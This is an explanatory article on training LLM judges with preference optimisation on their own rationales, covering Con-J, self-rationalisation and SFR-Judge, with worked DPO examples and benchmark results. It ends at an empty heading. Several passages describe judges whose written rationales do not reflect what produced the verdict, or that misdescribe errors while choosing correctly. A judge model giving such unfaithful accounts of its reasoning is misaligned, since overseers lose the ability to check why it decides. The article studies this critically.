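# Training LLM judges on their own rationales, and whether better rationales mean better judgements

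## LLM judges, rationales and preference optimisation

A large language model (LLM) acts as a judge when it evaluates answers written by people or other models. Its verdict is either a score or a choice of the better answer. Many judges also write a rationale, which gives reasons for the verdict. The rationale and the verdict together make up a judgement.

Since 2024, several groups have trained LLM judges on judgements the judges wrote themselves, to improve their decisions. They collect these judgements in pairs and mark one of each pair as preferred, usually because its verdict matches a human label. They then train the model to be more likely to write the preferred judgement and less likely to write the other.

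### A judge at work

A sample input from *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows what an LLM judge does. The question is how high a rectangular prism is if its volume is 96 cubic decimetres and its base area is 16 square decimetres. Answer 1 sets out the formula, substitutes the numbers and gets 6. Answer 2, which is shorter, divides 96 by 16 and gets 5. The judge must weigh coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then reply with a rationale followed by the number of the better answer. A sound reply, invented here for illustration, would be: "96 divided by 16 is 6, so answer 1 is right and answer 2 contains an arithmetic error. Better answer: 1."

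Now suppose the judge had written, "Answer 1 is longer and explains its steps. Better answer: 1." The verdict is still right, but the reason is poor, because it would support a long wrong answer just as well. The judge might also write the sound sentence about the division when length actually tipped it towards answer 1, and nobody could spot this by reading the rationale. So whether the verdict is right, whether the rationale is good, and whether the rationale shows what produced the verdict are separate questions.

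*Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge* (Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the judge's two tasks, scoring and choosing. In the scoring task, the judge receives a conversation, one answer and a criterion such as factuality or safety, and returns a rationale and a score from 1 to 5. In the choosing task, it receives two answers and returns a rationale and the index of the better one, 1 or 2.

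*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out a weakness in each task. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairings and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring avoids that, but a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes. In the prism example, a scoring judge that sees only answer 2 has no rival "6" to prompt it to recheck the division.

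### Scalar reward models

The usual alternative to a judge is a scalar reward model, which outputs a number for an answer and no rationale. Developers typically build one by adding a small layer to a language model, so that the model produces a single score $r$. They train it on pairs of answers to the same question $q$, a preferred one $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

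$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,a^+) - r(q,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that $a^+$ is the better answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into this probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a much higher score for $a^+$ gives close to 100%. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people preferred score higher than the alternatives.

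Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, print three answers about Schrödinger's cat with the scores that one such model gave them. The correct answer, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but that version scored 4.47. A longer version of the false answer scored 4.66. By the formula above, the long false answer has a 54% chance of being better than the correct one. Liu and colleagues attribute its higher score to its length, but they could only work that out by comparing the texts, because the model gave no explanation with the score.

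### What judges are for, and why people want reasons

Zheng and colleagues coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" while looking for a faster and cheaper alternative to human raters for comparing chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key. GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

LLM judges, first used to evaluate models, now also help improve them. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, list two such uses: supplying the reward when developers train another model, and picking the best of several candidate answers when a model is in use. A judge that supplies the reward is a generative reward model. Its mistakes probably do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge rewards.

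Rationales are useful partly because people can check them. Zheng and colleagues show GPT-4 comparing two explanations of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. GPT-4 preferred the second, writing that it was accurate and gave three examples (interest rates, inflation and employment), while the first was repetitive and lacked clear examples. The preference was right, since the first mostly repeats the phrase "increasing the money supply". But the second answer has mortgage rates going up when the Fed buys bonds, and such purchases actually raise bond prices and so push interest rates down. Readers can tell that GPT-4 missed this error only because its rationale called the answer accurate.

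Ye and colleagues add that written reasons make it easier to keep people involved in supervising a model. Trivedi and colleagues hope that a judge which learns to reason better will also score better. But *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), lists unreliable and hallucinated rationales among the known faults of LLM judges.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its limits

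The simplest way to train a judge is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example texts. SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(j^+ \mid p)$ over many examples, where $p$ is the prompt (the instruction, the question and the answers), $j^+$ is a good judgement, and $\pi_\theta(j^+ \mid p)$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, writes exactly that judgement. This makes each good judgement more probable.

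Good and bad judgements share most of their words. Ye and colleagues give the example of a judgement that answer 2 is better because answer 1 contains logical errors, and the same judgement with the numbers swapped. Each is correct for some prompts and wrong for others. A model can lower its SFT loss considerably by learning the shared phrasing without learning which number goes where. Trivedi and colleagues similarly object that SFT shows the model only correct judgements to copy, so it never sees incorrect ones to avoid.

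### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a shortcut for training chatbots on human preferences. The standard method had two stages. Developers first fitted a scalar reward model to the preferences, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the best possible model under that penalty gives each text $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $x$ is the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

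$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels, and the developer can train the language model directly on the pairs without fitting a reward model first. For a judge, the two texts are a preferred judgement $j^+$ and a rejected judgement $j^-$ on the same prompt $p$, and the loss for one pair is

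$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(j^+ \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^+ \mid p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(j^- \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j^- \mid p)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the judge in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference. Each fraction measures by what factor the probability of a judgement has changed since training began. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the judge close to the reference, and $\sigma$ is as before. The full loss averages this expression over all pairs.

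In the earlier prism example, $j^+$ is the sound reply that ends in "1", and $j^-$ is "Answer 2 is brief and gets straight to the result. Better answer: 2." The log-probabilities below are invented, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Start of training | After some updates |
|---|---|---|
| $\log \pi_\theta(j^+ \mid p)$ (reference: −42) | −42 | −38 |
| $\log \pi_\theta(j^- \mid p)$ (reference: −40) | −40 | −46 |
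| Change in $j^+$ minus change in $j^-$ | 0 | 4 − (−6) = 10 |
| The same times $\beta$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\sigma$ of that | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Before the updates, the bad judgement is about seven times as probable as the good one ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). Afterwards, the good one is roughly 3,000 times as probable as the bad one ($e^8$). The pair also has less effect as training goes on. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of each update scales with one minus the figure in the $\sigma$ row, and here that difference falls from 0.50 to 0.27. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight.

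The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the log-probabilities had instead gone to −45 and −53, the changes would be −3 and −13. The gap would still be 10 and the loss still 0.31, but the model would be less likely to write the good judgement than when it started. Ye and colleagues mix a very small amount of SFT loss into DPO to guard against this general kind of over-optimisation.

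DPO trains a judge on its whole judgement, including the rationale. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and nearly all the tokens in a judgement belong to the rationale. In outcome-only training, a developer prefers one judgement to another purely because its verdict is correct. If the judge chose answer 1 for its length in the preferred judgement, DPO will make that reasoning more probable too. Some ways of building the preference pairs also take the rationale into account.

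### Online reinforcement learning

DPO as described trains on a fixed set of pairs. In online reinforcement learning, the judge writes new judgements throughout training and is repeatedly updated using the rewards they receive. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains judges this way on comparisons where a program can check the verdict. A common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), came from the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on models for mathematics. The model writes a group of replies to one prompt, and GRPO scores each reply by subtracting the group's mean reward from the reply's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight judgements have the right verdict, and a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is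 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. The six correct judgements get +0.58 each and the two wrong ones −1.73, so training pushes harder against each of the rare mistakes than towards each correct judgement. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the rewards don't differ and the judge learns nothing from the group.

### Measuring accuracy

Researchers test a trained judge on pairs of answers where they already know which is better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 3,000 such pairs, covering ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected answer, so guessing scores 50%. By May 2025 the best models exceeded 95%, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argued in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the test was no longer useful for them. They also found superficial clues to which answer was the chosen one. In the mathematics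 items, for example, the chosen answers put the result in a box and the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a model could do well on those items without checking any mathematics.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them new. Except in one category on ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Malik and colleagues had generative judges either choose the best of four answers or rate each answer alone, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. Two papers' figures on this test may therefore come from different tasks.

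RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, tests for the weakness in the Schrödinger's cat example. It pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. Each answer comes in a short version, a long version, and a long version with formatting. The "hard" score covers comparisons where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. JudgeBench, from Tan and colleagues, has 350 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, and one is objectively correct.

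Researchers can use BiGGen Bench for the scoring task by comparing a judge's scores with human ones. Its 765 items span 77 tasks, and each item has a reference answer and its own scoring guide. HelpSteer3-Preference is mainly a source of training data. It contains 40,476 comparisons, each rated by three to five people, who also had to justify their choice in one or two sentences.

A judge can also favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and GPT-4 reached the same result both times in only 65% of cases. Claude-v1, another model of that period, was consistent in 24% and favoured the first answer in 75%. Position-consistent accuracy therefore counts a comparison as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. If a judge prefers the prism answer "6" when it comes first but switches to "5" when that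 comes first, it scores one out of two on ordinary accuracy and zero on position-consistent accuracy.

Position-consistent accuracy can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. If a judge gets 60 comparisons out of 100 right in both orders, 30 right in one order only and 10 wrong in both, its ordinary accuracy is 75% and its position-consistent accuracy is 60%. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% and 0%, and one that tosses a coin each time scores 50% and 25%. Tan and colleagues use a slightly more lenient version in JudgeBench, which also accepts a correct choice in one order and a tie in the other.

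We can use these measures to test whether training a judge on its own judgements makes its verdicts more accurate, and by how much. Trivedi and colleagues hypothesise that good rationales go with good verdicts, and that scores become more accurate as rationales improve. Accuracy figures alone can't test this hypothesis, because a judge that prefers "6" for its length gets the same mark as one that did the division.

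## How a judge's own rationales become training pairs

Preference datasets usually record which of two answers people preferred, but not why. *Think-J* (2025), a paper on training judges to reason, starts from this gap. DPO needs two complete judgements for each comparison, including their rationales, so developers have a model write many judgements and use the preference label to sort them.

### Con-J: sample, sort and pair

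*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, introduces a method called Con-J, for "contrastive judgments". Training starts with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and about 220,000 comparisons in creative writing, mathematics and code. For each comparison, one annotator marked the better answer and a second checked the choice, but nobody wrote a rationale for the judge to copy.

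The untrained model first writes eight judgements of the same comparison. Ye and colleagues sample at temperature 1.0, which is random enough for the eight to differ. In one mathematics problem from their paper, soldiers are building a 2,000-metre line and average 350 metres a day for three days. The question is how much they must build on each of the remaining two days. Answer 1 calculates the remaining distance, 2,000 − 350 × 3, as 1,400 metres and gets 700 metres a day. Answer 2 calculates it as 950 metres and gets 475, which is right. The judgements below are invented.

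| | Rationale | Verdict | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 × 3 is 1,050, which leaves 950 metres, or 475 a day. Answer 1 subtracts wrongly. | 2 | correct |
| B | Both use the same expression, but answer 1 gets 1,400 where it should get 950. | 2 | correct |
| C | Answer 2 shows one more step, so it is clearer. | 2 | correct |
| D | Answer 1 forgets to divide by the two remaining days. | 2 | correct |
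| E | Answer 1 ends with a full sentence that restates the question. | 1 | incorrect |
| F | Both answers are right, but answer 1 is more direct. | 1 | incorrect |
| G | 350 × 3 is 1,050, which leaves 950 metres, or 475 a day. | 1 | incorrect |
| H | A long explanation that runs into the length limit. | none | incorrect |

A program sorts the judgements by their verdicts alone. H counts as incorrect because it has no verdict. Ye and colleagues cap judgements at 512 tokens, and they found that the judge wrote longer judgements as training went on unless they treated the cut-off ones as incorrect.

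Next, they pair correct judgements with incorrect ones. The printed algorithm forms every combination, which would give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs here, but the text gives a maximum of four, so perhaps they keep only some of them. They then use DPO to train the judge to prefer the correct judgement in each pair.

In the pair of C and G, C has the right verdict but a poor rationale, since an extra step doesn't help if it's wrong. G does the arithmetic correctly but names the wrong answer. DPO will make C's remark about the extra step more probable and G's correct arithmetic less probable. D is worse than C. Its reason is false, because answer 1 does divide by two. If training uses all sixteen pairs, C or D is the preferred output in half of them.

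The SFT term from the previous section has a weight of one millionth. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO initially raises the log-probability of a preferred judgement with a weight of 0.05, 50,000 times as large. Ye and colleagues keep the SFT weight this small because every preferred judgement follows the same template, with one field for the rationale and one for the verdict. A larger weight would quickly make that template more probable, which they worry could damage the judge. But when they removed the term, the preferred judgements ended up less probable than before training. The drop was largest in mathematics, where accuracy also fell.

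### Hints, for when all the judgements agree

Sampling often fails to produce a pair. If the model gets a comparison right 95% of the time, all eight judgements will be correct in about two cases out of three ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), leaving none to reject. It matters more when all eight are wrong and there is no correct judgement to prefer, because these are the comparisons the model most needs to learn from.

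Ye and colleagues use hint-driven sampling to get at least one pair from every comparison. They prompt the model twice more, telling it once that answer 1 is better and once that answer 2 is better, and ask for a rationale each time. The two replies make one extra pair. If a reply doesn't follow the template, they ask for the rationale alone and insert it into the template with the hinted verdict. The DPO loss uses the ordinary prompt, without the hint, so the judge learns to give the rationale it wrote for the correct verdict, without being told the verdict.

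The idea of a hint goes back to the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method for training models on their own reasoning. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes how STaR keeps the rationales that led to correct answers and fine-tunes the model on them. For problems the model got wrong, STaR supplies the correct answer and has the model write a rationale that leads to it. Con-J adds the incorrect hint because DPO also requires a rejected rationale. Leaving the hints out made the judge clearly less accurate.

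Hints weaken the connection between verdict and rationale. A correct verdict reached without a hint is some evidence that the model's reasoning was sound, because bad reasoning leads to wrong verdicts more often. A hinted verdict provides no such evidence, because the model was given the verdict before it wrote the rationale. In the soldiers problem, a model told that answer 2 is better could justify that verdict by redoing the subtraction or by praising the layout, and either response would go into the training set as a preferred judgement.

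Mahan and colleagues also trained STaR-DPO, a judge much like Con-J. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and paired its own rationales that led to correct verdicts with those that led to incorrect ones. For a companion version, STaR-SFT, they trained the model to imitate only its own correct judgements.

### Self-rationalisation: pairs by distance from the true score

When a judge scores answers from 1 to 5, its verdict can be slightly or very wrong, and Trivedi and colleagues use the size of the error to choose their pairs. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they start with a trained judge. To make it, they fine-tune one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to score single answers and another to choose between two, then merge their weights. The training sets for this stage come from the developers of the Prometheus judges, who, according to Ye and colleagues, built such data by prompting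 GPT-4. The judge therefore learns to write judgements from another model's examples before it trains on its own.

The merged judge then writes ten judgements for each input, with the rationale before the score. A pair consists of a preferred judgement, whose score equals the true score, and a rejected one, whose score is off by at least a minimum margin. Suppose the true score is 4 and the judge gives 4 five times, 3 twice, and 5, 2 and 1 once each. With a margin of one point, each of the five correct judgements pairs with each of the five others, giving 25 pairs. With a margin of two, only the judgements that gave 2 and 1 can be rejected, leaving 10 pairs.

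Trivedi and colleagues got better results with the two-point margin, which they attribute to higher-quality preference data. It seems plausible that a judgement that gives 3 instead of 4 is often about as reasonable as the "correct" one. The margin also probably produces fewer pairs from middling answers than from very good or very bad ones, because when the true score is 3, only a 1 or a 5 is far enough away.

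DPO on pairs from 5,000 inputs produces a new judge. That judge writes ten judgements for each of 500 sampled inputs, and a second round of DPO trains it further on these judgements. The second round is small, but its rejected judgements are mistakes the improved judge still makes, whereas a single long round would keep correcting the original judge's mistakes.

The sorting again depends on the score alone. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this and state their assumption that bringing the judge's scores closer to the true ones should implicitly improve its reasoning too. They also tried using the judge's most common score in place of the true one, and having the judge rate its own judgements, including the rationales, but neither worked as well.

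*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a more elaborate loop of the same kind. The judge writes a plan for the evaluation and then carries it out. It samples several plans and several attempts at each, with the two answers shown in both orders to account for position bias. Repeated rounds of DPO then train the judge on pairs of these plans and attempts.

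### Learning from another model's judgements

Not every judge trained in this way learns from its own texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, trained a family of judges at Salesforce called SFR-Judge, and for most of the data they relied on a teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The teacher writes 20 judgements per prompt, and the label sorts them into correct and incorrect as before. The training set has 680,000 pairs of three kinds:

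- About 70% are pairs of full judgements, such as A preferred to E in the soldiers problem.
- About 15% are pairs of bare verdicts. The prompt asks for no explanation, and the pair is simply "2" preferred to "1".
- The remaining 15% reverse the task. The judge receives the question and a correct judgement, and has to write out the answers that the judgement describes. The original answers are preferred to an attempt by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The aim is for the judge to learn what answers that earn a given judgement actually contain.

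The students are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 12-billion-parameter NeMo, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is also the teacher. The two smaller judges therefore learn from another model's judgements, while the largest starts as a copy of its teacher and so in effect learns from its own.

Wang, Xu and colleagues add the SFT loss without scaling it down, whereas Con-J does scale it down, though they average it over the length of the text. They justify adding the loss by calling the preferred judgements "nearly-gold", because the verdicts match the labels. Judgement D also meets that standard. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that a judgement with a correct verdict can contain an inconsistent or hallucinated critique.

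In *FairJudge* (2026), a stronger teacher writes the preferred judgement in each pair, and the current judge or a weaker one writes the rejected judgement. This probably gives the judge better rationales to learn from, but the two texts will also differ in style, so the judge can lower its loss by sounding more like the teacher without judging any better. In Con-J, one model writes both texts, so the judge has less of a style difference to exploit.

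*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) uses neither human labels nor pairs of judgements. A model answers a question, then writes a slightly altered version of the question and answers that too. The second answer should be a good answer to the altered question but wrong for the original. For the soldiers problem, the altered question might ask how many metres remain in total, and its answer would be 950. The method assumes that the first answer is better.

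The judge then compares the two answers 15 times. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues randomly pick one judgement with the correct verdict and use it for SFT. If all 15 are wrong, they drop the comparison. They repeat this over several rounds, each time fine-tuning the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct on judgements from the latest version. Mixtral 8x22B, another open model, wrote the judgements for the first round, and the judge wrote its own after that. As the judge improves, it gets more of the comparisons right at least once, so the training set should grow to include harder ones.

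### How a verdict label changes the rationale

All these methods use information about the verdict to change the probability of a text that is mostly rationale. Write a judgement $j$ as a rationale $r$ followed by a verdict $v$. The probability of the whole is the probability that the judge writes $r$, times the probability that it then gives $v$. In logarithms,

$$\log \pi(j \mid p) = \log \pi(r \mid p) + \log \pi(v \mid p, r)$$

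Mahan and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both split a loss into these two parts. In DPO, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes

$$\beta\big[(\Delta r^+ - \Delta r^-) + (\Delta v^+ - \Delta v^-)\big]$$

Here $\Delta r^+$ is the change since the start of training in the log-probability of the preferred rationale, and $\Delta v^+$ is the change for the verdict that follows it. The terms with a superscript minus are the same quantities for the rejected judgement. The label only determines which judgement is preferred. A change in the rationale's log-probability counts exactly as much as an equal change in the verdict's.

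Nearly all of any increase in the preferred judgement's log-probability has to come from the rationale. A judge that has just written "answer 1 subtracts wrongly" will almost certainly choose answer 2. If it does so with 95% probability, the verdict's log-probability is already −0.05, and it can't rise above zero. The rationale's log-probability might start at −40, so it has far more room to rise.

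The rejected judgement can become less probable in two different ways. Suppose A is preferred to E, $\beta = 0.1$, and each verdict starts with a 95% probability once its rationale is written. The two columns below show invented extremes.

| Change in log-probability | New rationales | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A's rationale (checks the subtraction) | +4 | 0 |
| Verdict 2 after A's rationale | 0 | +0.05 |
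| E's rationale (praises answer 1's last sentence) | −6 | 0 |
| Verdict 1 after E's rationale | 0 | −9.95 |
| Preferred total minus rejected total | 10 | 10 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In the first column, the judge learns to check the subtraction and to stop praising the closing sentence. In the second, it praises answer 1 as often as before but still chooses answer 2. Both judges become more accurate on this comparison, and they have the same loss. Real training presumably produces a mix of both changes.

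Another reason Wang, Xu and colleagues worry about the balance is that only a few tokens in a long judgement determine the verdict, and the rest may dilute the training signal. SFR-Judge's training data therefore includes pairs of verdicts without rationales. These pairs train the verdict directly, but they don't teach the judge which reasons to give.

### Why the label does not pick out a rationale

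The probability of a verdict is a sum over all the rationales that could come before it:

$$\pi(v \mid p) = \sum_r \pi(v \mid p, r)\,\pi(r \mid p)$$

A label indicates that the total probability of choosing answer 2 should be high, but not how the judge should divide that total among rationales. One judge might check the subtraction and choose answer 2 85% of the time, praise the extra step and choose answer 2 5% of the time, and choose answer 1 otherwise. A second judge might check the subtraction 5% of the time and praise the extra step 85% of the time. Both choose answer 2 in 90% of their judgements, so we can't distinguish them using the label for this comparison.

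Among correct judgements, which rationales training rewards often depends on what the model tended to write before training. If three of its four correct judgements praise the layout, three quarters of the pairs reward that praise. Self-Taught Evaluators draws one correct judgement at random.

This probably matters less over a whole dataset. A rationale like "Answer 2 shows one more step" leads to the right verdict only when the fuller answer is better. Suppose the fuller answer is better in 60% of comparisons, while checking the arithmetic gives the right verdict in 90%. A hundred judgements of the first kind would then include 60 correct and 40 incorrect ones, and a hundred of the second would include 90 and 10. Training should therefore favour checking, even though no label mentions it. This is probably the best reason to expect Trivedi and colleagues' assumption to hold.

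But training here favours reasons that predict the label, which needn't be good reasons. If annotators had picked the fuller answer 90% of the time, praising the extra step would predict the label as well as checking the answers. The argument also fails for rationales like D. A judge might detect that answer 1 is wrong but regularly misdescribe the error. Its verdicts would be right every time, and DPO would reinforce the false description along with the correct verdict.

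Con-J's output on the soldiers problem suggests that the gap is real. After training, the judge correctly chose answer 2, but in its rationale it called answer 1 "straightforward and accurate", said that answer 2's result was also correct, and never mentioned the subtraction. GPT-4o, which Ye and colleagues used to grade the rationales, gave this one 2 out of 5 for correctness.

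## How much accuracy the training adds

Judges trained on preferred and rejected judgements choose the better answer more often, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing the trained judge with the untrained model measures the whole effect of training, while comparing it with the same model after SFT measures what the rejected judgements add. A comparison with another model, such as GPT-4o, may help a developer choose a judge, but it is weak evidence about the training because the two models also differ in size, data and age.

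The table shows these comparisons for three judges from 2024, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B). The decimals are Pearson correlations between each judge's scores and reference scores, where 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judge and test | Untrained | SFT only | With DPO | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rationalisation (8B), RewardBench | 66% | 68% | 76% | Prometheus 2 (8×7B): 74% |
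| Self-rationalisation, human scores on BiGGen Bench | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.52 | Prometheus 2: 0.52 |
| Con-J (7B), text creation | 53.6% | 54.6% | 72.4% | GPT-4o: 55.6% |
| Con-J, mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 85.0% | GPT-4o: 74.8% |
| Con-J, code | 61.7% | 63.5% | 70.1% | GPT-4o: 68.1% |
| SFR-Judge (8B), choosing, seven tests | 71.3% | 73.2% | 80.9% | GPT-4o: 76.8% |
| SFR-Judge, scoring, four tests | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.68 | GPT-4o: 0.75 |

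### Choosing improves more than scoring

On tests where the judge chooses between two answers, SFT adds one or two points and DPO adds between 7 and 21 more. On tests of scoring, SFT raises the correlation by about 0.1 and DPO adds only 0.02 or 0.03. One plausible reason is that to score answers, a judge has to learn what a 3 or a 4 means under a given set of criteria, and examples teach that directly. To choose, it mainly has to notice what is wrong with one of the answers. An untrained model already does this some of the time, and DPO makes it do so more often.

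The small gain in scoring may be due to chance. If each of BiGGen Bench's 765 items counted once, a correlation near 0.5 would have a standard error of roughly 0.03, as large as self-rationalisation's improvement over SFT. The judge's correlation with GPT-4's scores rose somewhat more, from 0.60 to 0.65.

The self-rationalisation judge in the SFT column learned from examples written by another model, so the column doesn't test SFT on the judge's own judgements. Trivedi and colleagues ran a closer test, which they call best-of-N, where they sampled ten judgements, kept one with the true score and fine-tuned the judge on it. Its RewardBench score fell slightly, from 68% to 67%. Taking the majority verdict of five judgements, known as self-consistency, left the score at 68%. The eight-point gain from DPO therefore seems to depend on training against rejected judgements, not just on sampling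 more. However, the same starting model reached 72% when fine-tuned without rationales, so 68% was a fairly weak baseline.

The gain was also uneven. Accuracy rose from 79% to 88% on ordinary chat and from 65% to 74% on reasoning, but only from 53% to 56% on hard chat, which matched the untrained model's score. The method can produce larger gains on hard chat. Ye and colleagues trained a public version of Con-J on about 80,000 comparisons from an open dataset, and its accuracy on hard chat rose from 44.8% to 79.6%.

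### Comparisons with other models

Con-J's gains are much smaller when measured against a scalar reward model that Ye and colleagues trained from the same base model on the same comparisons. Con-J scored 72.4% to the scalar model's 69.4% in text creation, 85.0% to 84.8% in mathematics, and 70.1% to 69.4% in code. Only the difference in text creation was statistically significant. The preprint's abstract called the two models comparable, while the published abstract says that Con-J outperforms the scalar model. On these figures, "comparable" is the fairer description for mathematics and code. In mathematics, Con-J improved on the untrained model by almost 22 points, and the scalar model achieved nearly all of that gain without producing rationales.

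In text creation, both the untrained model and GPT-4o were barely better than chance. A strong general model can presumably recognize competent writing, so the training probably taught Con-J a good deal about these particular annotators' preferences. That is useful if the judge will serve the same people, but it may not carry over to others.

*Think-J* repeats the scalar comparison with two base models, both trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 preferences. With Llama-3-8B, the trained judge scored 84.1% on RewardBench and the scalar model 83.9%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 85.3% and 77.3%. When the researchers split a noisier dataset into four groups by quality, the scalar model matched or beat the judge on the two cleaner groups. On the other two, the scalar model's accuracy fell sharply, even below chance, while the judge's held fairly steady. A judge may therefore be the safer choice when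 the labels are poor.

The comparison with Prometheus 2, the larger judge in the table, is weaker evidence for self-rationalisation. Trivedi and colleagues' judge beat Prometheus 2 by two points on RewardBench and tied with it on human scores. But their judge started from a different base model and learned from the Prometheus developers' training data before DPO, so the two-point lead can't be credited to the base model, the data or DPO alone.

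SFR-Judge beats GPT-4o on average in tests of choosing between answers, and its 70-billion-parameter version reaches 84.3%. The order reverses on some tests, including one of long answers to questions, where GPT-4o led the 8-billion-parameter version by 76.5% to 68.9%. GPT-4o leads in scoring answers, partly because four of the six correlations in that average are with scores from GPT-4, a related model, and only two are with people's scores.

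### Which ingredients matter

Learning from rejected judgements is the most consistent source of improvement in a judge's choices. When Ye and colleagues removed the DPO loss and trained Con-J only to imitate its correct judgements, most of the gain disappeared, possibly because the model would often have written those judgements anyway.

It is less clear whether SFT should come first. When Trivedi and colleagues applied DPO directly to the untrained Llama, it gained one point on RewardBench, but its accuracy on the safety items fell from 75% to 68%. With SFT first, a single round of DPO on 8,000 samples reached 73%. Con-J, however, gained up to 22 points without a separate SFT stage. It had far more training data, and its only task was choosing, so it may have needed SFT less.

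Hints, which tell the model the verdict before it writes a rationale, also help. Without them, Con-J scored 11.1 points lower in text creation (61.3%), 7.6 lower in mathematics (77.4%) and 1.9 lower in code (68.2%). Part of this difference may come from extra data, because some comparisons yield no training pair without a hint. *Think-J* offers some evidence that the hints themselves help. Its researchers trained a separate "critic" model to write a rationale for a given verdict, and used it to supply the missing half of each pair. This method scored 83.2% with Llama, against 81.2% for ordinary sampling, and 83.3% with Qwen, against 81.7%. Training on rationales that a model wrote to fit a known verdict can therefore improve verdict accuracy.

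For judges that score, the quality of the pairs matters as well. Trivedi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

| Pairs used for DPO | RewardBench | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 68% | 0.49 |
| True score preferred, rejected score at least 1 point away | 73% | 0.46 |
| True score preferred, rejected score at least 2 points away | 75% | 0.52 |
| Majority score preferred, rejected score at least 2 points away | 72% | 0.51 |

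After DPO with the narrow margin, the judge was better at choosing and worse at scoring than before, perhaps because a score one point off is often as reasonable as the true one.

The last row is harder to explain. In that row, the judge's most common score replaced the true one, so DPO used no labels, but the judge still gained four points on RewardBench, compared with seven with true labels. Majority voting at test time had no such effect, so the gain must come from something other than the voting itself, and not all of the improvement comes from learning what people prefer.

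When Wang and colleagues trained the 8B SFR-Judge without the pairs of bare verdicts, its average on the choosing tests fell from 80.9% to 76.3%. SFT alone gave 73.2%, so 4.6 of the 7.7 points that the rest of the training added depended on pairs that contained no rationales. The judge still wrote rationales during these tests. Leaving out the task of reconstructing answers from a judgement lowered the choosing average by only 0.6 points and slightly improved scoring.

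### Testing both orders

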